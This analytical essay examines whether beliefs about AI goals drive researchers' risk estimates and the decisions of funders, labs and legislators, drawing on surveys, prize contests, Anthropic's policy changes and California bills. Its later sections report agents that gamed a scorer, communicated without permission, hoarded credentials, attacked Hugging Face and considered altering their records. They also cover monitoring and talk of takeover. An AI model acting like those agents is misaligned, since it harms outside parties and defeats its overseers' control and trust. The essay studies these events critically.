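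Field also asked when people should build AGI, defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The four options ranged from never to as fast as possible. People who thought AIs would be tools without goals tended to think that the risks were overstated and that someone could always switch off a misbehaving system. Field calls this perspective "AI as controllable tool", and people who held it tended to want AGI sooner. People who expected self-preservation drives to emerge tended to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, a perspective Field calls "AI as uncontrollable agent".

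The two perspectives are clusters of beliefs, and Field doesn't report how many people held every belief in either one. The links within them may also be weak. Field's diagram connects two answers if their correlation is at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. The diagram also leaves out the statements with weaker correlations, which makes the two perspectives look more distinct than they would if it included all nine statements.

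### Wanting AGI sooner, and still wanting safety work

The closest thing to a policy preference in Field's survey is when respondents want AGI to arrive, and this varies with their beliefs about goals and control. Respondents who wanted AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn AIs off, while those who wanted it never to arrive gave 1.8. But preferred dates also correlated strongly with how serious people thought the risk was. Someone might want to go slowly because they expect AI to have goals, or because they think the risk is high for other reasons, and Field doesn't separate the two. People who favor fast progress might also find it easier to believe that AI will be a harmless tool.

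Of all respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the paper's abstract gives 78), and only 17 per cent agreed that safety work often wastes time. If everyone rated both statements, at least 14 per cent of respondents both expected tools without goals and favoured concern, because the 37 per cent who held the first view and the 77 per cent who held the second add up to 114. That is more than a third of the people with the tool view. By the same reasoning, more than half of them didn't agree that safety work often wastes time.

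Industry staff, for example, were the group most inclined to call the risks overstated but the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time. Engineers who have had to fix unreliable software may value safety work for reasons unrelated to catastrophe.

The survey fits the pattern one would expect if views about AI goals mattered for choices that require large sacrifices, such as how fast to build AGI, and hardly at all for choices that require little sacrifice. It is weak support, though, because a respondent could agree with the "should be concerned" statement and still oppose every bill on AI and every grant for safety research.

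### Is the gap about goals?

The three groups gave similar answers about self-preservation drives, with averages of 3.71, 3.35 and 3.36. They differed more on whether the risks are overstated, where safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. If the groups disagreed about risk mainly because they disagreed about whether AI will develop such drives, their answers about the drives would probably differ more.

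Safety researchers and academics differed by about 0.36 standard deviations on the drives and 1.43 on whether the risks are overstated (a standard deviation measures how widely the answers to a statement vary). By a rough calculation, beliefs about the drives would explain only a quarter of this gap in concern, even if differences in those beliefs produced equally large differences in concern. Under the same assumption, answers to the tool statement would explain about a third of the gap between safety researchers and academics and half of the gap between safety researchers and industry staff.

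Safety researchers and academics differ by 1.24 standard deviations on the statement about switching AIs off, nearly as much as on the statement about risk. Many academics apparently expect something like a drive for self-preservation but also think people could deal with it. The superforecasters who went through Carlsmith's premises disagreed with him on a similar point, whether people would contain the damage. Views about the off switch can depend partly on views about AI goals, since a system with goals might resist being switched off. But a person could also doubt the off switch because companies depend on the system or because copies of it are running elsewhere.

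The wording may have hidden some of the disagreement about goals. Industry staff leaned towards agreeing both that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives and that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives. If each of them had treated the two statements as opposites, the average scores would add up to 6, but they add up to 6.86. Some may have taken "future AIs" to mean AIs in the next few years and "sufficiently advanced AIs" to mean much later ones. The tool statement also combines two questions, whether AIs will be tools and whether they will have goals or drives, so someone who expects AI to resemble Toner's bureaucracy has no clear way to answer it.

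All these comparisons rest on very few safety researchers, between seven and ten depending on how they are counted. Field gives their share as 9.3 per cent, which would be about ten of the 111 respondents. The published shares for all the occupations fit a total of 86 respondents much better, which would mean eight safety researchers. The safety researchers' averages suggest seven, since each is a whole number of sevenths (3.71 is 26/7 and 1.57 is 11/7). By the same test, the industry averages come from 14 people and the academic ones from 55.

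In a group of seven, one person switching from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would move the average by 0.57 points, more than the gap on self-preservation drives. A standard 95 per cent interval for the true gap between safety researchers and academics runs from about −0.4 to 1.2 points on that statement, and from about 0.8 to 2.6 on the statement that risks are overstated. So the survey is decent evidence that the groups disagree about risk, but it can't rule out a substantial disagreement about drives. Neither interval accounts for who chose to reply, or for the likelihood that most of the seven came through one fellowship.

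### Unfamiliar or unconvinced

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting it. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. Of these, 29 per cent thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. People who knew the term were also less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23.

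Reading about instrumental convergence might make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about it. One part of the survey could help distinguish these explanations. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, then presented the nine statements again. Three of the texts were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article that didn't mention AGI. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the differences between the texts' effects were too small to distinguish from chance.

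A five-minute excerpt is a poor substitute for knowing a literature, so this doesn't refute Field's suggestion, but it makes it less plausible that sceptics would change their minds just from hearing the argument. Also, 51 per cent of respondents already expected self-preservation drives, though most of them had at most heard of the term for the theory behind that expectation.

### Risk estimates and the preferred pace

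AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run much larger surveys of researchers since 2016. Its latest, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. The response rate was about 10 per cent, as in Field's survey, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The article also says the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

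The median researcher put the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. When AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster one, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one, but 72 per cent wanted more research on AI safety.

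These shares also imply that many researchers who gave high estimates didn't prefer a slower pace. Across the three versions of the question about extinction, 51 per cent of researchers gave an answer of at least 10 per cent. Even if this group included everyone who preferred a slower pace, the remaining third of the group (17 per cent of the sample) did not. This assumes that the people who answered each question were alike. Some may think that careful companies would lose out in a slowdown, or that faster progress in medicine is worth the risk.

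Support for safety research goes well beyond the people most worried about AI goals. Only 46 per cent of researchers thought that a powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern. At least 26 per cent wanted more safety research without being that concerned about goals. Other worries could explain their support, since 83 per cent of researchers were that concerned about AI making false information easier to spread.

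Between the 2023 and 2024 editions, the median estimate rose from 5 to 10 per cent, and the share who preferred a much slower pace rose from 5 to 9 per cent. This is weak evidence that rising estimates changed the preferred pace, because medians jump between round numbers. The 2023 mean for the same question was already 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts' *FAQ* also notes that one of the four versions of the question had a median of 10 per cent in 2023, when the others had 5, so a change in wording can move the median as much as it moved between the two editions.

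Cybernews ran a smaller poll after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, questioning 103 researchers in the first nine days of October, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 64 per cent found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently writing about the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to either slow or stop development. Most respondents, though, saw the major risks in how people might use AI and in its effects on society, so many of those who wanted to slow down may have had no view about AI goals.

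Interviews can show reasons that a poll misses. The non-profit Palisade Research filmed current and former employees of leading laboratories, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises the first twelve interviews. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he considers absurdly high, but said he would leave only if he stopped believing that his work reduced the risk. A higher estimate of the risk might only make him more determined to stay. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, so they aren't typical employees.

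### Nearly everyone supports regulation

People with very different views of AI risk can give the same answer when a survey asks only whether AI needs regulation. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) describes an earlier comparison of American voters with AI experts. The voters thought society-wide risks were more likely and more serious than the experts did, but both groups favoured regulation.

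*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) modelled how survey answers depend on one another. In it, 93.4 per cent of people who thought current regulation wasn't strict enough supported legal requirements for AI, but so did 72.9 per cent of those who thought it was too strict. The two groups presumably had different laws in mind.

Experts have also agreed on more specific measures. Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 of them for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), including people from Google DeepMind, universities and Open Philanthropy. On average, the respondents agreed with all 50 statements about what laboratories should do, such as assessing risks before releasing a model and letting outsiders audit it. Like the joint statements by opponents, the survey shows that people can agree on a long list of measures when they don't have to implement them.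 A laboratory with a release date would have to choose which of the 50 to carry out properly, and experts who endorsed the whole list might disagree about that choice.

Some recent surveys are better suited to this question. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked the same people whether AI is a risk or an opportunity, how predictable its consequences are, and whether it requires regulation. Individual views of risk can therefore be compared with policy preferences, but only through the broad question about regulation, which nearly everyone answers the same way. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) improved on this by separating support for slowing AI down from support for banning advanced systems. But its score for bans averages three items, one on AI smarter than humans, one on the data centres needed to train it and one on sentient machines. Someone worried about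 superintelligence but not sentience could therefore get the same score as someone worried about sentience but not superintelligence.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, came closer to measuring what interventions achieve. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. With cost-effective precautions, they put only five above 10 per cent. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses would count as a catastrophe, so these figures aren't comparable with estimates of extinction. Deciding whether to adopt a measure requires knowing how much it would reduce risk and what it would cost. A follow-up survey could ask the same experts how much the reduction would depend on whether AI systems pursued goals of their own.

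### What a decisive survey would ask

The 2023 forecasting study asked people how new information would change their risk estimates, and Field asked respondents what they believed and when they wanted AGI. A decisive survey would ask each person how a finding about AI goals would change both their risk estimate and their policy choice.

The finding has to be about behaviour, or respondents will have Chalmers's verbal dispute on the questionnaire. The central question might be:

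*Suppose researchers established that the most capable AI systems will hide information, copy themselves or resist being switched off whenever that helps them finish what they are doing, even if nobody told them to. Which of the measures below would you choose? Now suppose researchers established that they won't, even when it would help and nobody is watching. Which would you choose?*

Before this, respondents would estimate how likely the finding is. For each case, they would estimate the chance of a stated catastrophe by a stated date if nobody adopts any of the measures. The Harvard event study shows why that condition matters. Its question resembled AI Impacts' but added the word "unimpeded" in brackets, and the median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent. Much of the difference between the two surveys' answers must come from who attends a public event on existential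 risk, but nobody can say how much comes from the added word.

The measures need prices and enough detail that all respondents judge the same thing when they consider, for example, a pause. The list should include a cheap measure, such as accident reporting, and an expensive one, such as a long pause. It should also include a fixed sum to divide between research on hidden goals and other safety research, because respondents who can tick every box don't have to reveal their priorities. Asking how much of the risk each measure would remove in each case would show why a choice changed. If someone's risk estimate rose from 2 to 20 per cent and their choices stayed the same, goals would be a belief crux for them but not an action crux.

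People are poor at predicting their own reactions, and someone who sees the case where systems resist beside the case where they don't may feel that a sensible person ought to answer them differently. To check for this, the researchers could show each case to a different half of the respondents and compare the groups. But if one person would switch to supporting a pause and another to opposing it, the averages wouldn't change. It would be best to use both methods, with separate samples.

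Field's sample would be much too small. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in support from 50 to 60 per cent, researchers would need nearly 400 respondents in each half of the sample. At a 10 per cent response rate, they would have to invite almost 8,000 people, and AI Impacts has invited well over that number.

Decision-makers would be harder to reach. In the study of 272 experts, only 21 of the 227 who named a type of employer worked for a government or a leading AI company. A survey of legislators will never have 800 respondents, so researchers might have to interview a few dozen and ask about pending bills. They could return after the next serious incident to see whether the legislators who had said a finding would change their vote had changed it.

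## What has changed the decisions of funders, laboratories and legislators

Until somebody runs such a survey, the nearest substitute is the record of what funders, laboratories and legislators decided and the reasons they gave. For each decision, we can ask whether they would have chosen differently if they had changed their mind about AI goals.

Published reasons may not be the real ones. A company that pauses training after an embarrassing breach will talk about safety even if its managers were worried about lawsuits or press coverage. A foundation may decide on a grant first and find the argument for it afterwards. Reasons are more credible when someone commits to them in advance, as one foundation did, with prices attached.

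### The Future Fund's price list

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a foundation financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its mind about AI. The probabilities in the table come from *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*. They were Beckstead's own, and he called them fair betting odds.

| Claim | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
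|---|---|---|---|
| If anyone develops AGI by 2070, humanity loses control of it and goes extinct or loses most of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| Someone develops AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| Someone develops AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

Beckstead thought it quite possible that the fund's work on AI was a misguided sideshow, that AI deserved even more attention, or that the fund was working on the wrong parts of the problem. Learning that any of these was true would change how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. He paid only for large changes to its probability estimate because they would have clearer consequences for its work, but he didn't say which grants the fund would cancel if the estimate fell to 7 per cent or add if it rose to 35.

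The first claim is about AI goals almost by definition, since the fund described loss of control as AI systems acquiring undesirable objectives and pursuing power in unintended ways. A proof that AGI would have no objectives of its own should therefore have won $1.5 million, while a proof that it would have them would probably have reached neither threshold. Beckstead found Carlsmith's probabilities fairly reasonable, though perhaps a little low overall. If his own 15 per cent had the same structure, with an 80 per cent chance of strong incentives to build AI that plans towards objectives, becoming certain of those incentives would have raised his estimate only to about 19 per cent, far short of 35. Sceptics could have lowered his estimate to 7 per cent by persuading him that the probability of those incentives was 37 per cent, or to 3 per cent by persuading him that it was 16 per cent.

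In a footnote, Beckstead explained that the fund wanted information that would change its decisions, "which requires changing our beliefs". Those decisions do depend on the fund's beliefs, but not only on its beliefs about the size or timing of the risk. One reader pointed out that nobody could win a large prize by showing that the fund was working on the wrong parts of the problem, a possibility Beckstead had raised himself. The reader also thought it would be much easier to change the fund's estimate of the cost of solving alignment by a factor of ten than to lower its probability from 15 per cent to 1.5, and that either would change the value of a dollar spent on AI by the same factor. Another reader gave a longer list of arguments that the prize excluded, including that nobody can do much about the risk, that some other risk is more pressing, and that long-range forecasts are too unreliable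 to carry much weight. Beckstead replied to the first reader that the fund had started with something it could explain and judge fairly cleanly.

Readers also argued about the thresholds. One wanted the fund to pay for every bit of movement, because two essays that each moved an estimate halfway to a threshold might both win nothing, and an author with evidence on both sides had a reason to leave out the evidence for one side. Another replied that moving a tenth of the way to a threshold is worth only about a hundredth as much to a decision-maker, as in the earlier budget example. They disagreed about whether the fund should pay for informativeness, which paying for every bit of movement rewards, or for decision value, which a threshold rewards crudely.

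Would-be entrants had the more practical complaint that a probability doesn't show the reasons behind it. Several said they couldn't tell which arguments Beckstead had already considered and rejected. The experiment never produced a result, because FTX filed for bankruptcy that November and the fund's staff resigned. The fund's grants therefore ended for reasons unrelated to its views on AI. Beckstead wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

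### Six winners at Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy (2023) described its contest, which offered $225,000 in prizes, as a successor to the Future Fund's. The questions were how likely AGI was to arrive by 2043, and how likely losing control of it was to cause an existential catastrophe if it arrived by 2070. The judges gave 67 per cent of the weight to whether an essay changed their beliefs about AGI's arrival or the threat from it, and 33 per cent to whether it clarified the concepts. They could also credit an essay for identifying a crux that showed which research to do next, but the criteria didn't include whether any grant should change.

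Before reading the entries, the panellists estimated the probability of catastrophe at anywhere from about 5 to about 50 per cent. People at one foundation can evidently work together even when their estimates of the risk differ tenfold. But some of the panellists came from the foundation's global health team, so this doesn't show that people with estimates of 5 and 50 per cent favoured the same AI grants.

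The contest drew 135 entries. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winners, at least two of which were directly about AI's goals. David Wheaton estimated a less than 1 per cent chance that deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training to pursue other goals later, would arise by default. Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably existentially safe. The other winners included an essay on what interest rates imply about AGI and one that used historical precedents to estimate the risk. Open Philanthropy separately gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for the institute's 2022 tournament, which Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its own views on AI.

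One reader guessed from the list of winners that Open Philanthropy must now be less worried. Schukraft answered that he wouldn't interpret the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton". He said the foundation had asked for the best challenges to its views, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical than the judges. His announcement didn't mention any change to grants.

A small shift in belief could have justified moving more money than the contest paid out and still not have been worth drawing up a new budget for, as with the foundation that had $100 million to divide. The contest is therefore weak evidence that disputes about goals don't affect grants. Its judges may have found the arguments unconvincing, or thought their effect too small to act on.

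### Pausing only with a lead

Laboratory leaders' decisions are harder to understand, because some of them give high estimates of the risk and keep building. In a 2023 interview, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. His estimate included misuse and conflict between people as well as failures of the AI itself, so a proof that AI would have no goals would remove only part of it. Like the company director who signed a petition for a treaty and approved a training run, he can consistently keep building if he thinks that his company would barely lower the risk by stopping alone.

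Anthropic has written a version of this reasoning into its rules. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The company replaced that policy with a new version on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and *Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, both have an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

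*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, identifies two justifications Anthropic had for changing its policy. The main one was that the risk depends on every leading developer. If Anthropic slowed down to add safeguards and others didn't, less responsible companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The other was that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so could require very costly safeguards or even a pause.

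Neither justification depends on whether AI systems pursue goals. If Anthropic became sure that they do, it would have more to fear from its competitors' models as well as its own. If it became sure that they don't, it would have less reason to pause, and the rewrite would still free it from the old commitment. But if it reversed its view of its rivals, it would lose the main justification, so by the company's own account their behaviour was the action crux.

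A belief about goals could still matter in combination with a belief about rivals. Return to the company whose pause had to cut the risk by 2.5 percentage points to be worthwhile, and which would remove a twentieth of the risk by stopping alone and half of it if everyone stopped. Let s be the chance that the others follow. The company should pause if

risk × (0.05 + 0.45s) > 0.025

If the risk is 10 per cent, pausing makes sense only if s, the chance that rivals would follow, is above 44 per cent; if the risk is 20 per cent, s has to be above only 17 per cent. A director who puts s at 30 per cent should therefore pause if she estimates the risk at 20 per cent but not if she estimates it at 10 per cent, so a finding about AI goals could change her decision by changing her estimate. If she puts s at 5 per cent, she should pause only if the risk is above about 34 per cent.

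Blaming rivals is convenient for a company that wants to keep going for other reasons, such as revenue. The best evidence that Anthropic was sincere is that it had stated the condition earlier. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving an insider's personal views, says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. It also concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise. A condition that a company announces early is more credible than one it first mentions when a commitment becomes hard to keep, but the early warning doesn't show how much revenue mattered.

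The second justification is a problem for the conditional law discussed earlier, which relies on evaluators to find out whether AI systems pursue their own goals. A company that evaluates its own systems has the incentive that Anthropic described, and it has most reason to miss the finding that would trigger a pause.

### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, and Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that it lasted two weeks. OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra* says that a longer hold on its largest planned training run ended on 28 August.

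In its account that month, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It said that, without proper safeguards, capable agents could now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human had directed. It used the pause to strengthen and test the security of its research systems, and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Before starting the largest run, it wanted more evidence from smaller experiments that its models were aligned. It now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in this kind of training or in evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff should stop the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

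Most of OpenAI's response, like accident reporting, would make sense even if the agents had no goals of their own. OpenAI also cited the capabilities of its forthcoming Astra model, a reason unrelated to the incident. The hold on the largest run is harder to justify without assuming that models have goals, because "evidence of alignment" is evidence about what a model is disposed to pursue. The same damage by a human intruder would have given OpenAI a reason to improve its security, but not to require better-aligned models.

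The pause was also short. In the earlier example, the loss from a long pause was equal to 0.025 of a catastrophe. If that pause lasted ten years, the loss from two weeks at the same rate would be about 0.0001, so a two-week pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point. People with very different views of AI goals could agree to such a pause.

The timing gives a rough check on the stated reasons. By late May, an internal team had seen agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. In early July, OpenAI dealt with a security incident caused by agents, then restarted the evaluations. The pause came only after agents had broken into another company and the public knew about it. Harm and publicity may have led OpenAI to pause when evidence about its agents hadn't. OpenAI's explanation is that the leaders handling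 the July incident didn't know what the agents' messages meant. Both could be true. In either case, a finding can't be an action crux in practice until it reaches someone who can act on it.

### What the agents were trying to do

A contrary reading is that goals mattered a great deal. OpenAI's systems had surely had security faults before, but the July breach was new in that hundreds of agents had persistently worked towards an outcome nobody wanted. On this reading, that is why the company treated a security breach as a warning about loss of control.

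METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best available test. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents attacked mostly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, which they believed would check how they had got their answers. They already had a way to produce the answers and weren't mainly trying to steal them. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so the agents could have had full marks days earlier.

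This is strongly goal-directed in the behavioural sense. The agents kept pursuing a passing score through several obstacles, including an imaginary one. Some put their own tasks at risk to help the others. OpenAI also noticed agents that had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of behaviour, and here it arose from the modest goal of passing a test.

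The evidence that the agents had lasting goals of their own is weaker. Their original aim came from the task and from training that rewards high scores. One researcher suggested to METR that the agents' interest in helping one another may have come from training in teamwork, but METR couldn't investigate this. In every case the investigators saw, agents that reasoned about altering their own records aimed to trick the automated scorer, not people. A few agents refused to take part because they thought the attack was unethical. When OpenAI later tested how readily a model would compromise its infrastructure, the rate fell more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. Behavior driven by a fixed hidden goal would probably depend less on the setting, unless the model had a reason to behave well in the ChatGPT setting.

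Many of the tasks were also impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that between 30 and 40 per cent of its target programs can't be broken in the required way, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Some readers of the report on LessWrong, posted there as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, concluded that the benchmark had helped cause the incident and that people should stop using it. If the benchmark were the whole explanation, better tests would be a more suitable response than a pause in training. OpenAI did some of each, and it now also trains models to report a broken task or stop safely. Because its response addressed several explanations, we can't tell which one it believed.

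Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, drew a much darker conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Writing in a personal capacity, she said that, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thought that agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company within another six months. A commenter wondered whether "rogue agency" was the wrong description for a system that was trying very hard to finish its task, and so found it useful to communicate, hide information and influence the evaluator. Without the word "goal", their descriptions of what happened in July are nearly the same. Cotra and the commenter may still disagree about whether later systems would act this way when no score was at stake, which would be a reason to estimate the risk differently.

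METR's investigation couldn't settle this. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Answers to these questions would distinguish a lasting goal from a bad habit in a badly designed test. The investigators couldn't run the main model. They also had far too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which sometimes made the behaviour sound more innocent than it was. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced how it drafted the report. One LessWrong reader argued that an investigation on such terms wasn't independent in any sense.

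So the contrary reading is partly right. Persistent, unauthorised pursuit of an outcome is close to the reason OpenAI gave for the pause, and it might not have paused if a single agent had accidentally found unsecured access. But OpenAI could decide to pause without anyone believing that the agents had goals beyond passing the test. It had received two earlier versions of METR's report by mid-August, so the findings about motives may have influenced the pause, but its published reasons don't depend on them.

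### What legislators vote on

Legislators have the added difficulty of voting on a particular text. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. Its definition of critical harm included mass casualties from a weapon made with a model's help, and comparable harm from a model acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime for a person. A legislator could vote for the bill without deciding whether such a model had goals.

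Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. He objected that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Neither objection is about AI goals, but evidence that only the largest models develop dangerous goals could have weakened the first, because it would be a reason to regulate those models first. Even that evidence might not have changed his decision, since technology companies had lobbied hard against the bill.

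A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The law covers some goal-like behaviour without relying on a theory of goals. Developers must report a model that uses deception to get around their controls or monitoring if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

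Support for another California bill, SB 813, depended more on trust in institutions. As introduced in 2025, it would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and given developers of certified systems a defence in some lawsuits. Two people who agree completely about AI goals could still disagree about the bill. One might support it because they think government is too slow to inspect AI, while the other might oppose it because they expect companies to look for a lenient certifier.

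Trust is also the crux of the disagreement over who should investigate the next incident. The LessWrong reader who objected to METR's terms wanted investigators to have the powers of the American board that investigates plane crashes, and thought legislatures should consider making companies submit to them after serious incidents. Whether that is a good idea depends mainly on whether companies will allow a proper investigation voluntarily. The answer would affect what anyone learns about the agents' goals. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask what "motives" drove the agents' misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. The 2026 investigation covered only one of these two questions.

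### Is it all about how hard alignment is?

Some people think these disputes come down to how hard alignment is, the question at the centre of Ray's exchange with Anthropic's employees. Anthropic gave the question a similar role in its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, which described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for the difficulty of making AI safe. The company said that in the most pessimistic scenario, its job would be to gather evidence that the problem couldn't be solved in time and sound the alarm, so that the world could try to prevent anyone from building dangerous AI.

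If that is right, AI goals matter more than most of the published reasons suggest, because alignment is hard largely because it is hard to control what goals a system ends up with. A finding about goals would change views on alignment, which would then change strategy.

The decisions above don't fit this explanation well. GovAI identified two justifications for Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, and neither was that alignment had turned out to be easier. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard might still join a laboratory if she is sure that no government can stop the race, while someone who thinks it is only moderately hard might favour a treaty because he trusts governments to enforce it.

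A tenfold disagreement about how much of the risk an intervention removes matters as much as a tenfold disagreement about the risk itself. Open Philanthropy's panellists disagreed about the risk by a factor of ten, and in the example of the company deciding whether to pause, the fraction removed varies just as much depending on whether its rivals follow. Views on alignment could explain most differences in strategy only if people disagree much more about the risk than about what other companies and governments will do. The surveys described earlier asked many people to estimate the risk but hardly anyone to estimate what other companies and governments will do.
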